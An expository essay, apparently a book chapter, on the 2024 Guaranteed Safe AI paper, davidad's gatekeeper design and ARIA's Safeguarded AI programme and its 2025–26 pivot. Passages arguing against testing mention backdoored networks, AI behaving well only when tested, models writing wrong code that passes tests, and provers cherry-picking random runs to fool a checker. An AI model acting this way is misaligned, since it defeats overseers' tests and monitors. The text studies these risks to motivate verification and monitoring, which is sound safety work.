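By autumn 2023, Russell, davidad, Bengio, and Tegmark and Omohundro had all published plans for AI systems with some kind of mathematical guarantee. About six months later, these five published a paper with twelve other coauthors.

### From Bletchley to Berkeley

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Dalrymple and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple himself learned there how similar their agendas were, and that this was a key cause of the paper.

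Ben Goldhaber and Nora Ammann turned the discovery into a project and coordinated the writing. Goldhaber looked for promising new research agendas to support at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. Ammann had worked on bringing ideas from other disciplines into AI safety. They later described the writing in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Goldhaber recalled that several distinguished researchers seemed to be arriving at the same framework. He hoped that a clear account of what their plans shared, and where they differed, would bring more people into the field.

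Davidad had wanted a paper like this for at least half a year before the Bletchley summit. In the roadmap he contributed to Kolly and Segerie's April 2023 post, he proposed a position paper by many well-known authors to win over the AI companies. The summit may still explain why these particular people agreed to write together.

FAR.AI dates its Berkeley *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* to 19 April 2024 and presents the position paper as its result. The first public version appeared only three weeks later, on 10 May. Since Goldhaber mentions a series of workshops, the authors had probably written much of the text before they met in Berkeley. They revised the paper on 17 May, the day Joar Skalse announced it on the Alignment Forum, and again on 8 July.

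The first two listed authors are Dalrymple and Skalse, an Oxford researcher who studied how machines learn goals from rewards. The acknowledgements list lead, core and contributing authors separately. The seventeen include the people whose agendas the paper brings together, as well as two verification specialists, Clark Barrett of Stanford and Alessandro Abate of Oxford. Ding Zhao of Carnegie Mellon works on the safety of self-driving cars. Joseph Halpern had helped write one of the formal definitions of harm. Joshua Tenenbaum and Tan Zhi-Xuan, both at MIT, build probabilistic models of how people think and infer each other's goals.

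Ammann said that many of the authors had different views about how to implement the framework. The paper described what their approaches had in common, so each could sign it while still thinking that some of the others were wrong about how to do it.

### Did they converge independently?

According to the organisers of the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, the scientists "had independently converged" on this family of approaches. Goldhaber was more careful on the podcast, saying "almost independently or to some extent independently". The difference matters because agreement is better evidence for an idea when people reach it separately.

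Some of the authors had worked together before. Russell and Tegmark wrote the 2015 article on research priorities with Daniel Dewey, in which they already described a safety proof as a theorem about an environment and a requirement. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their 2023 paper together. Russell and Seshia were both professors at Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, hosted Russell's talks in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar, and Bengio signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause.

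Davidad also knew about part of the overlap before Bletchley. When a reader asked whether the Open Agency Architecture was basically Russell's proposal, he answered that he saw a lot of similarity. Bengio became worried about AI independently, but he may have worked out part of his proposed solution in conversation with davidad. He added quantitative guarantees to his May 2023 proposal only in a later revision, and by February 2024 he was crediting one of his ideas to davidad, whom he called a collaborator.

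Authors who had never met could still have learned the scheme of system, environment and requirement from formal methods. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry applied it to AI in 2016, and Wing adapted it to trained models in 2021. In the July version of the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues added a passage disclaiming any novelty for the three-part design. Researchers who decide that AI systems need formal guarantees adopt the three parts along with the method. Seven agendas that share the design are therefore much weaker evidence for it than seven separate discoveries would be.

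The authors started from different problems. Russell worried about machines that pursue a badly chosen objective, Seshia about cars in traffic, and Tegmark and Omohundro about attackers who are cleverer than the defenders. Szegedy wanted computers to read mathematics. Ammann couldn't give the history of every author's views, but she thought they mostly shared a sense that people should expect more from safety methods than purely empirical work can deliver. That seems right. The authors became dissatisfied with testing largely independently, but they had much of the solution in common.

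### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. There can be a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and the same is true of the specification.

Goldhaber's example on the podcast was an AI system that makes plans for power infrastructure. Suppose it decides every five minutes how much electricity each power station should produce. The specification might be that the grid's frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The world model would describe how the frequency responds to supply and demand, how quickly demand can change and how often a station breaks down. The verifier then has to establish that

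P(φ fails | π, W) ≤ δ,

where π is the plan, W is the world model, φ is the specification and δ is the largest acceptable risk. If the verifier can't establish this, the plan has no guarantee.

Goldhaber mentioned a risk of one in a million. An AI system that makes a plan every five minutes makes 105,120 plans a year, so if that risk applies to each plan, the chance that at least one fails in a year could be about 10%. To be useful, a guarantee has to specify the period it covers as well as the risk.

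The world model in this definition is, at least conceptually, separate from the AI system. Ammann made this point on The Cognitive Revolution when the interviewer raised the common question of whether language models have formed an internal picture of the world. People write the specification in terms of the world model, and the verifier uses it to work out what a plan would do. The AI system that plans for the grid could be a neural network with a completely wrong picture of the grid, or none at all, but its plans would then usually fail the check.

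Without a world model, a specification could refer only to the AI system's inputs and outputs. An ordinary program can enforce a rule of this kind, such as "Never order more than 400 megawatts from station 3." Enforcing "Never cause a blackout" requires predicting the effects of each order, because the same order might be harmless on a mild night and disastrous during a storm. In announcing the paper, Skalse explains that the authors want specifications to cover outcomes, which is why a world model is essential. The model needs only as much detail as the specification and the system's intended setting require, so a grid model would include storms but could leave out most of biology.

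A specification can also be a list of prohibitions instead of a score for the AI system to maximise. It can forbid the system to copy itself to other computers, change its own code or communicate outside approved channels. Russell complained that under the "standard model" a machine pushes whatever its objective omits to an extreme. A list of prohibitions can omit things too, but the machine gains nothing by going further once it has met them all.

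### One model, several, or a weighted mixture

The definition allows the use of a single world model, a set of models or a distribution over models. This choice can decide whether a plan passes, since a plan whose average risk is acceptable can still fail under the worst model in the set. Two companies could therefore both describe a product as "guaranteed safe" to within 5 in a million and mean different things.

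The broad wording let each author keep a preferred way of handling uncertainty. Davidad's credal sets are sets of models, and Bengio's theories with their posterior probabilities form a distribution. Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs about a processor would typically use one description of the hardware. The definition also allows a distribution over specifications, so it covers Russell's assistance games, in which the machine isn't given the real preferences and assigns a probability to each possibility.

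### The seven agendas

Dalrymple and colleagues name seven agendas as central examples of the approach. The agendas differ in what they guarantee, and even more in the kind of model the guarantee depends on.

| Agenda | What the guarantee would establish | About what | Relative to which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy's autoformalization | A program does what its formal specification requires | Software written by an AI system | The rules of the programming language |
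| Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant systems | A device acts only when it has met a formal rule | Hardware and software | A description of the device and the physics it relies on |
| Wing's trustworthy AI | A trained model is fair, robust or private | The trained model | The process that generates its data |
| Seshia and colleagues' verified AI | A system with learned parts has a required property | The whole system, such as a car | A model of the environment, with assumptions to monitor |
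| Russell's provably beneficial AI | People are better off with the machine than without it | The machine's choices towards people | A model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences |
| Bengio's cautious scientist | The probability of harm is below a limit | A single proposed action | Theories weighted by how well they explain the data |
| Davidad's agenda, which began as the Open Agency Architecture | The risk stays within limits under every model in a set | A policy | Formal models that people have reviewed |

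In the first row, the model is very reliable because people designed the programming language and can look up what each instruction does. Tegmark gives an example in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about work with Ziming Liu. They trained a neural network that learned to add binary numbers perfectly, though nobody could see what method it had found. An automated procedure then analyzed the network and produced a Python program that used the same method. They translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved it correct.

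The proof covers every pair of numbers, which Dijkstra said testing could never do for his multiplier. It also needs almost no world model, because addition doesn't depend on the weather or on what people want. Tegmark calls it a toy example, meant to show that the approach isn't impossible. Addition is an especially easy case because everyone agrees on the right answer. For a system that advises patients or runs a power grid, writing the specification and the world model would probably be most of the work.

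The models further down the table are harder to get right because they have to describe future loan applicants, city traffic or human behavior. The last two agendas are meant to cover almost any kind of danger, so their models would have to include much of science.

Russell's agenda fits least well, because the off-switch theorem describes an ideal machine, and no verifier checks whether a particular real machine behaves like it.

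### The argument against relying on tests

The case for this work depends on testing being insufficient. Ammann compared AI with bridges. In the 1870s, she said, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now say that a particular bridge has less than a one in a million chance of collapsing in that time if nobody overloads it. They rely on a theory of loads and materials, so they don't have to build copies of the bridge and count how many collapse.

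Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can support an estimate of how often a system fails, and give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help. But this estimate is weaker than it first appears, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, the developers would need about three million miles with no failures. If they changed the software after two million, they would arguably have to start again.

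More driving would fix that problem, though it would be expensive. It would not help with the two problems Ammann considers most important. One is that the system may hide its failures. A network can have a backdoor, which makes it behave normally until it receives a particular input. If the trigger is one specific pattern of 40 bits, there are about a trillion possible patterns, and a million random tests would have roughly a one in a million chance of including the right one. An AI system that recognised when people were testing it could also behave normally only during tests, even if nobody had planted a trigger. Its developers would then have excellent test results but no information about how it would behave after release.

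She also worries that a powerful AI system changes the world it works in. A trading program might do well on ten years of market data, but once thousands of firms use it, the market consists largely of copies of the program reacting to each other, a situation the old data doesn't include. The more useful a system is, the more people will adopt it, and the less the original tests will resemble the conditions it works in.

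A proof handles the first problem very well because it covers every input within the model, including hidden triggers. The second problem is harder, because a world model built from ten years of market data would be wrong in the same way as the tests. A world model helps only if the modellers think to include widespread adoption, or allow for so many possible markets that the real one is among them. Its advantage over testing is that modellers can include a situation that hasn't happened yet, and other people can read the model and point out what is missing.

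This argument shows that tests alone can't support the strongest claims about safety, but it doesn't show that this approach is the only alternative. Dalrymple and colleagues promise in their abstract to argue for "the necessity of this approach", but later allow that it may not be the only route to safe AI. That more modest claim is easier to defend. Ammann was similarly unsure on the podcast whether a model-based approach was the only way to get quantitative guarantees. Goldhaber called evaluations "very valuable" and wanted to combine them with theory. A developer might also learn something about hidden behavior by examining the inside of a network, even if this doesn't produce a provable number.

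### When the world model is wrong

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how reliable a proof over n steps is when the world model can be wrong. They assume that the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, whatever has happened so far. After one step, the proof still covers the real system's behavior with probability at least 1 − ε. Each further step multiplies this lower bound by 1 − ε, so after n steps it is (1 − ε)^n, which depends heavily on the number of steps.

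| Steps | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% after 100 steps and close to zero after 10,000. When the total risk over n steps is small, it is close to n × ε, so a system that runs ten times as long needs a model that is wrong a tenth as often to keep the same guarantee. For the power grid, which gets a new plan every five minutes, a 99% guarantee for one year would require ε to be about one in ten million.

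These are lower limits, and the real system may do much better. Most model errors are harmless. If the model predicts a frequency of 50.01 hertz and the true value is 50.02, the prediction is wrong but the grid is fine. The formula counts every error as if it led to a disaster because the proof no longer applies once the model is wrong. Modellers can reduce ε by making vaguer predictions, such as a range of frequencies instead of one value. But the verifier then has to check the whole range, and may no longer be able to prove that the plan is safe.

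The formula also shows where effort would help most. If the proof allows a failure with probability δ, the total risk is at most δ plus 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Suppose δ is one in a million, ε is one in a thousand and there are 100 steps. The bound is about 9.5%, almost all of it from the model, so a better proof that reduced δ to one in a billion would make no practical difference.

Someone still has to estimate ε. If the model makes no errors in 300,000 observed steps, and those steps are representative, people can be 95% confident that ε is below about one in 100,000. According to the table, that is enough for a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps. But they could get nearly the same assurance by running the system itself for the same total number of steps, in 300 runs of 1,000 steps each, and seeing no failures, so the proof saves no testing in this simple case.

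It has changed what people test. They can check a model of the grid by observing the grid as it runs today, before they let an AI system control anything. They can then use the same model to judge other AI systems, whereas direct tests would have to start again for each one. They may also trust the model for reasons besides the 300,000 observations, such as well-established physics.

This only works if ε holds for the situations the AI system brings about. Under ordinary operation, the grid may never approach the conditions in which the model fails. An AI system that searches millions of plans could select one that passes because the model is wrong about those conditions, which is the danger Soares described in davidad's design. The formula accounts for this in principle, since it requires ε to hold whatever has happened so far. But observations of ordinary operation can't confirm that ε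 meets this requirement, so a small ε measured before deployment is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### Where the family ends

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component roughly by how much safety each would provide if it worked, and they place existing agendas on these scales. The scale for world models starts with no explicit model. It rises through learned simulators that nobody can read, then models that human experts have fully checked, to guarantees that hold in every possible world. The scale for specifications runs from none at all to one that captures everything anyone might want in any situation. The scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative guarantee to a formal proof.

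The bottom of each scale is outside the family, because the definition requires all three components and a quantitative result. If a company hires people to attack its chatbot and fixes whatever they find, the chatbot may well be safer, but the company has no quantitative result and no world model. The self-driving car with a million clean miles has a quantitative result but still doesn't qualify, because the result comes from counting failures on real roads rather than from a model of what the roads might be like.

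The boundary is less clear for methods that use random sampling. Suppose the grid's engineers simulate a plan 1,000 times in their world model and it never fails. They could report the observed failure rate of zero. That estimate will approach the true risk in the model as they run more simulations, but if the risk is one in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. They could instead calculate from the same batch that, with 95% confidence, the risk in the model is at most about 0.3%. A formal proof would cover every course of events the model allows, without sampling.

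All three have the same relation to the world model and differ only in the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues write in their abstract that the verifier provides "an auditable proof certificate", which suggests the third. In the body of the paper, they also accept limits on the probability of failure, and estimates that reach a true limit only as computing power or data increase. Bengio's programme needed the looser standard because it relied on a neural network that would get closer to the right probabilities with more computation. Tegmark and Omohundro had argued a few months earlier that a clever adversary can manipulate anything short of a proof, but they and Bengio signed the same definition without resolving this disagreement.

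"Guaranteed" seems the wrong word for an estimate that only becomes correct eventually. It fits a statistical bound with a stated confidence better, because the bound already limits how wrong the engineers are likely to be. The name would have been more accurate if the family had excluded anything weaker than such a bound, but the paper might then have lost one of its best-known authors.

The authors also left open whether people must be able to understand the world model. Davidad had insisted in 2022 that they must, and was willing to leave out whatever nobody understood. Bengio wanted a large neural network to represent the theories, and worried more about missing a good theory than about including one that people couldn't follow. Davidad's approach may produce a model that lacks something important, while Bengio's may produce one that contains it in a form no reviewer can find or correct.

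There was a similar disagreement about what to do with neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro would extract the algorithm and discard the network. Seshia and colleagues would keep the network and verify the system around it, with a simpler backup ready to take over. Davidad would train the network as a policy and have a checker verify its behavior in the world model. A research funder who accepted the whole definition would still have to choose among these approaches.

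### What the definition left out of davidad's plan

Davidad's influence on the paper shows in three ideas that were already in his Open Agency Architecture: the separation of a world model from the system that plans, a worst case taken over a set of models, and an untrusted AI system that has to produce a checkable proof. But the paper's definition includes only the middle of that design, where a checker compares a policy with a model and a list of requirements.

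The 2024 definition has no counterpart to the first and last steps of the 2022 proposal. Representatives of the people affected would first have agreed on what was negotiable, and AI systems would have helped them turn their wishes into formal requirements. At the end, a program would have searched for a fair compromise and the stakeholders would have voted. The 2024 definition doesn't specify who writes the specification or who may reject a system that meets it. The interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution thought the framework might still make AI governance more democratic, because people could argue openly about which behavior they want and how much risk they accept. That is possible, but a company could also write the specification alone and still satisfy the definition.

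Davidad had thought that no model could be good enough without something like credal sets. Under the 2024 paper's definition, they are optional, and a single model with ordinary probabilities is enough.

The core requirements also no longer include time limits, so a system can count as guaranteed safe without one. In the Open Agency Architecture, time limits were a backup. If the proof turned out to rest on a bad model, the agents would still stop and people could try again. A time limit would have been a natural requirement, because (1 − ε)^n falls quickly as n grows, and a limit keeps n small even when nobody knows ε very well.

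The largest omission is the purpose of davidad's plan. He wanted one very powerful policy, running for decades if necessary, that would get humanity through the period in which someone's AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Goldhaber described the aim more modestly, as helping society understand how safe an AI system is "in a specific narrow area". The narrower aim made the coalition possible, because a specialist in verifying cars could sign the paper without endorsing a plan for the whole planet. But an engineer could also meet the definition in full with a controller for one power station, without reducing the danger davidad set out to end.

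## The gatekeeper: from the Open Agency Architecture to the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

While the seventeen authors were working on their paper, davidad was also turning his plan into a publicly funded research programme. In 2023 he became a programme director at ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research, and the programme held its first workshop that December. Its founding document, or thesis, appeared at the start of February 2024. simeon c (2024) announced it on LessWrong in *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* and expected davidad to spend between £10 million and £50 million over three years. ARIA launched the programme that April with a budget of £59 million over four years.

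In the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), davidad proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out what another AI system would do in the real world and lets it operate only within limits that people have agreed on. In March, davidad added a note to his 2022 post on the Open Agency Architecture saying that he no longer used "OAA" as a proper noun, though he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture. The distinction is sensible because Drexler's model could lead to many designs, and davidad's new plan was only one of them.

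### How the gatekeeper works

Suppose that an operator wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on a power grid. The workflow would go roughly like this:

1. People and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. The AI systems propose changes based on scientific papers and data, and human experts review every change.
2. Developers take a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and train it to control the grid. They also train it to be easy to verify.
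3. Another version of the frontier model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and writes the proof out as a certificate.
4. A small, formally verified program checks the certificate. If it rejects the certificate, the developers keep training the controller or searching for a proof.
5. If it accepts the certificate, the people affected decide whether to deploy the controller.
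6. A monitor watches the deployed system and hands control to a simpler backup when it can no longer confirm that the system is safe.

Davidad would limit the AI systems in the first step to roughly human ability, while the controller and the proof searcher could be far more capable than people. This is presumably because human reviewers have to judge the world model, and a superhuman modeller might get a convincing error past them, whereas a program can check the proofs.

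The thesis gives an example of a specification, which in words is

P(someone is harmed if the AI controller acts, but would not be harmed if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

This rule would work badly for the grid. If the controller did nothing, the power might fail, and patients who depend on ventilators at home might die. The controller could then cut off those same patients without breaking the rule, because they would have been harmed anyway. Comparing the controller with the engineers who run the grid today would be better. The revised version from August, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), cites work by Halpern and others that quantifies harm relative to a default level of welfare.

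### A certificate for a power grid

Davidad hoped to support many kinds of certificate. One of them, the barrier certificate, gives every state of the system a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in any failure state, and on average it doesn't rise from one step to the next. If the score starts at s, the probability of ever reaching a failure is at most s, because the average score never rises above s and a failure with probability p would contribute at least p to that average.

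A grid might start with three spare power stations and fail if it ever has none. Each day there is a 9% chance that a spare breaks down; otherwise, engineers add one. The score is 1 with no spares, 0.1 with one, 0.01 with two, 0.001 with three and so on. A breakdown multiplies the score by ten and an addition divides it by ten, so after a day the average score is 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.991 times the previous score. Because the score never rises on average, the probability that this grid ever fails is at most its starting score, 0.001.

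As with the lift's invariant, the hard part is finding the score, and an untrusted AI system can do that. For a neural network that controls a real grid, even confirming that the conditions hold in every state can be very hard, so davidad wanted developers to train controllers in ways that make them easier to verify.

### The monitor and the backup

In a footnote to the thesis, Dalrymple describes how the handover could work, using a version of Simplex, the backup technique that Seshia and colleagues had recommended for self-driving cars. Before each action, a verifier has to establish that the backup would very likely still be able to bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't do this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over. It should still be able to bring the system to safety, because the verifier established this before allowing the previous action.

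Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a wall 40 metres away and needs 18.75 metres to brake. An AI system drives, and the verifier checks its decisions once a second. The AI system first proposes to keep going for another second. This would leave 25 metres, enough for the backup to brake, so the verifier allows it. The AI system then proposes the same thing again. This would leave only 10 metres, so the verifier refuses, and the backup stops the car 6.25 metres from the wall. Nobody has to understand the AI system, because the check covers only its next action and what the backup could do after it.

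The backup's guarantee still depends on the world model. If the road is icy and the brakes work only half as well as the model assumes, the car needs 37.5 metres to stop. The backup could still stop the car if it took control 40 metres from the wall, but not if it took control at 25 metres. The monitor therefore also compares the sensor readings with the model and warns when they disagree. In the first version of the thesis, a backup was one of several options. By August, Dalrymple had made it part of the plan, and wanted it to have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations than the main controller, even if it performed less well.

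### A smaller demonstration with a large purpose

The thesis kept much of the 2022 design. People would still review the world model and track every change to it. The model would use sets of probability distributions when nobody knew the right one, and an untrusted AI system would search for proofs. The thesis also kept the bargaining between stakeholders and their final decision on deployment, which the 2024 paper's definition left out.

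ARIA's programme was much less ambitious than davidad's 2022 proposal, which imagined a policy that might run for decades and build planetary-scale infrastructure. The programme only had to demonstrate a controller or decision-support tool that performed better and more reliably than existing methods in at least one narrow domain. The Next Web (2024), reporting the launch, mentioned electricity grids and supply chains as possible domains. Davidad wanted domains that scientists already understand, where the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. Success in such a domain would therefore not test his 2022 premise that people could build a good enough model of nearly everything that matters for human survival.

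But he still had his original purpose. He hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until they had made the world safe from rogue AI. He explained the reasoning with a game in which each of two sides can commit to this safer approach or race ahead with mainstream AI. Winning the race without an accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0.

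| | Other side takes the safer approach | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| You take the safer approach | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You race | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each side does best by matching the other's choice, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Both would prefer the safer approach, but a side that chooses it alone gets only 0.08. With these payoffs, a side should choose the safer approach only if it thinks the other is more than about 57% likely to do the same.

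The payoffs assume that the safer approach takes ten years and yields about 17% of mainstream AI's economic value in the meantime. Dalrymple thought that people at the time would have guessed 30 years and 3%. Under those guesses, two cooperating sides would each get about 0.23, less than the 0.28 they would get if both raced. The programme was supposed to change this perception by showing that the safer approach could be fast and profitable.

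Davidad also assumes, less visibly, that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in an accident. He chose this number to express the least confidence either way, not as an estimate from evidence. If both sides believed the risk was 10%, racing against a cooperative rival would be worth about 0.89, and each would race whatever the other did. With his other numbers unchanged, cooperation makes sense only if both sides put the risk above roughly a third. A demonstration on a power grid would not help convince them that the risk is that high.

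### £59 million and three technical areas

Davidad divided the programme into three technical areas and gave each an objection to refute.

| Technical area | Objection | Original plan | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Languages and software for models, specifications and certificates | ARIA expanded it |
| TA2, machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete economically | One institution trains AI systems for the gatekeeper workflow | ARIA cancelled it |
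| TA3, applications | Nobody would use such systems | Teams build safeguarded products for particular industries | ARIA redirected it to cybersecurity |

According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the first call for proposals offered £3.5 million for work in TA1. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects. Their leaders include Alessandro Abate, a coauthor of the 2024 position paper, and Vanessa Kosoy, whose theory had influenced davidad's use of credal sets. A later notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, advertised £14.2 million for software and user interfaces, with a decision after twelve months on whether to continue.

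TA1 teams would publish their work as open source, but TA2 teams would work in secret. Davidad worried that a method for making AI systems reliably meet a specification would also work for harmful specifications. He wanted a single British institution with excellent security and a board whose only mission was to ensure that the benefits to humanity outweighed the risks. ARIA (2024) therefore made its funding conditional on strong governance as well as technical ability.

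Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director on 7 August 2024. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) describes his job as advising the whole programme, with a focus on TA2 and TA3. That month's revision of the thesis moved closer to his approach by accepting risk estimates that converge on the right answer only as computing time grows.

A certificate for such an estimate could be a record of a randomised calculation, with random numbers from a public source. If the prover chose the numbers, it could dishonestly repeat the calculation until it got a favourable result. For example, if a plan fails in 1% of simulations, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

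By April 2025, nine teams had funding to study applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). In a call for TA2 proposals that month, ARIA (2025) still planned to demonstrate the workflow in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare.

### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit for TA2, after paying up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. It cancelled the selection shortly before the proposals were due. Davidad explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025).

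Davidad had told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the teams. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Davidad hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Davidad's reason was that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities that TA2 was supposed to develop, so a specialised team was worth much less than before.

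Davidad wanted to build better tools for those models instead. TA1 would now cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical systems such as grids. His first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models with the tools. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to write incorrect code that passes them, whereas a proof checker accepts only code that is proved correct in all cases. This advantage depends on people setting the specification, because a model that can choose its own can pick one that is trivial to satisfy.

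A few months later, ARIA changed TA3 too. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, there would be no second round of funding for physical applications such as grids and supply chains, although existing projects could finish. Davidad became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. She had coordinated the 2024 paper with Goldhaber and had worked on the programme since before it began.

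### The second thesis

In *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million from TA2 to the tools. A timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had also become "less likely", so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

Ammann starts from the premise that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. As an example, she cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. She wants AI agents to produce proofs along with their code.

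Existing proof software is designed for people, who work slowly and mostly one at a time. The new tools would let many agents explore different proofs in parallel, each with its own copy of the data. They would also combine the proof checker with the database, which would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. If one agent proved that a function never returns a negative number, a thousand others could rely on the result without rechecking it.

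The second thesis still includes the gatekeeper, but as one application among many. Ammann describes a controller with a monitor and a backup, and wants to certify how the three behave together. The programme's first priority is now cybersecurity. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had put formally verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, and the components withstood attacks by teams of experts. But verifying larger systems took far too much human effort, and Ammann hopes that AI can now do most of that work.

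ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals, dated 20 May, has one track for teams that build verified components and another for a team that attacks them. The attacking team can look for dangers that the proofs leave out. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, further teams can apply at any time and will work in eight-week sprints.

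### A technical idea that nobody has tested

ARIA's cancellation of TA2 wasn't a response to a failed attempt to build a gatekeeper. Davidad expected the necessary AI abilities to arrive without ARIA's money, which is mildly encouraging for the technical idea. But that is a forecast, and better mathematical ability in AI models doesn't guarantee that anyone can verify a neural network in a realistic model of a grid.

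The cancellations have left open the most important technical question, whether a controller with a proved limit on risk can outperform ordinary ones. TA2 was supposed to show that it could, at least in simulation, and TA3 was supposed to put such a controller to use. The programme ends in 2027 and now seems unlikely to do either for a power grid.

The industry projects have mostly published preparatory work. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. The team is working with companies to build and test such systems, but ARIA doesn't appear to have reported a gatekeeper in charge of a real supply chain. The theory teams were meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates.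 In May 2026, Ammann still described such a definition as an aim, though her reading list includes an April 2026 paper by two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining proofs that the parts of a system are stable into a proof about the whole.

Cybersecurity should produce results sooner, partly because it avoids the hardest part of the original plan. The world model for a firewall consists mainly of the rules of a programming language, the behavior of a processor and a list of things an attacker can do. People designed the first two and can look them up. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it would provide little evidence about whether people can model a power grid in a storm, let alone a whole society.

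Ammann also asks how far people can trust the AI systems that help them, a question the proof checker was meant to make irrelevant. As AI takes over the proving, people have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions, and they will need AI to help them find hidden mistakes there too. Ammann therefore lists as an open question whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

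### Why the politics failed first

Faster AI progress brought forward the AI systems that could write models and find proofs for davidad's plan, but it also brought forward dangerous systems and left governments less time to agree on how to handle them. Kolly and Segerie had warned in 2023 that the plan needed very capable AI and so would come late. In davidad's game, cooperation depends on both sides believing that the safer approach will bring benefits soon enough, and two years into the programme he had no demonstration to show them.

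ARIA gave a more specific reason for changing TA3. The original plan assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this assumption false. The assumption mattered because a gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that have to pass through it. If a criminal group can use a powerful model without a gatekeeper, even strong proofs about other models don't protect the group's victims.

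The change also removed some of the plan's safeguards. Davidad had wanted a public-spirited board to control the most sensitive work and decide what to release. He now expects AI companies to develop many of the same abilities in their ordinary business, without any such board. In 2026 he gave up on the kind of worldwide coordination his 2022 plan relied on.

Protecting likely targets requires much less agreement. A water company can install a verified firewall without waiting for its rivals or a foreign government to do the same, and the firewall works against an attacker's AI whether or not that AI has a gatekeeper. But the firewall protects only the connection it guards, so it would do nothing against most of the catastrophes on davidad's 2022 list, such as AI systems that gradually buy up the economy or persuade people to adopt their goals.

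## Critics and replies since the 2024 paper

ARIA changed direction before anyone had built a gatekeeper, so there is still no experiment that could settle the debate over guaranteed safe AI. Many critics like formal verification, and some use it themselves, but they doubt that it can do what Dalrymple and colleagues want. Some think nobody can model the world or specify harm well enough, while others think the proofs will come too late or developers won't use them.

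### Modelling the world

Dickson (2024) published the most detailed critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, on 20 August 2024, and argued that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has ever had one for the behavior of a machine in the physical world. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would raise the chance of success only from 50% to 60%.

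The dangers people worry about most are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argued that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of simulated time in a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require accurate starting data. In 2024, after years of work, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain in the same detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

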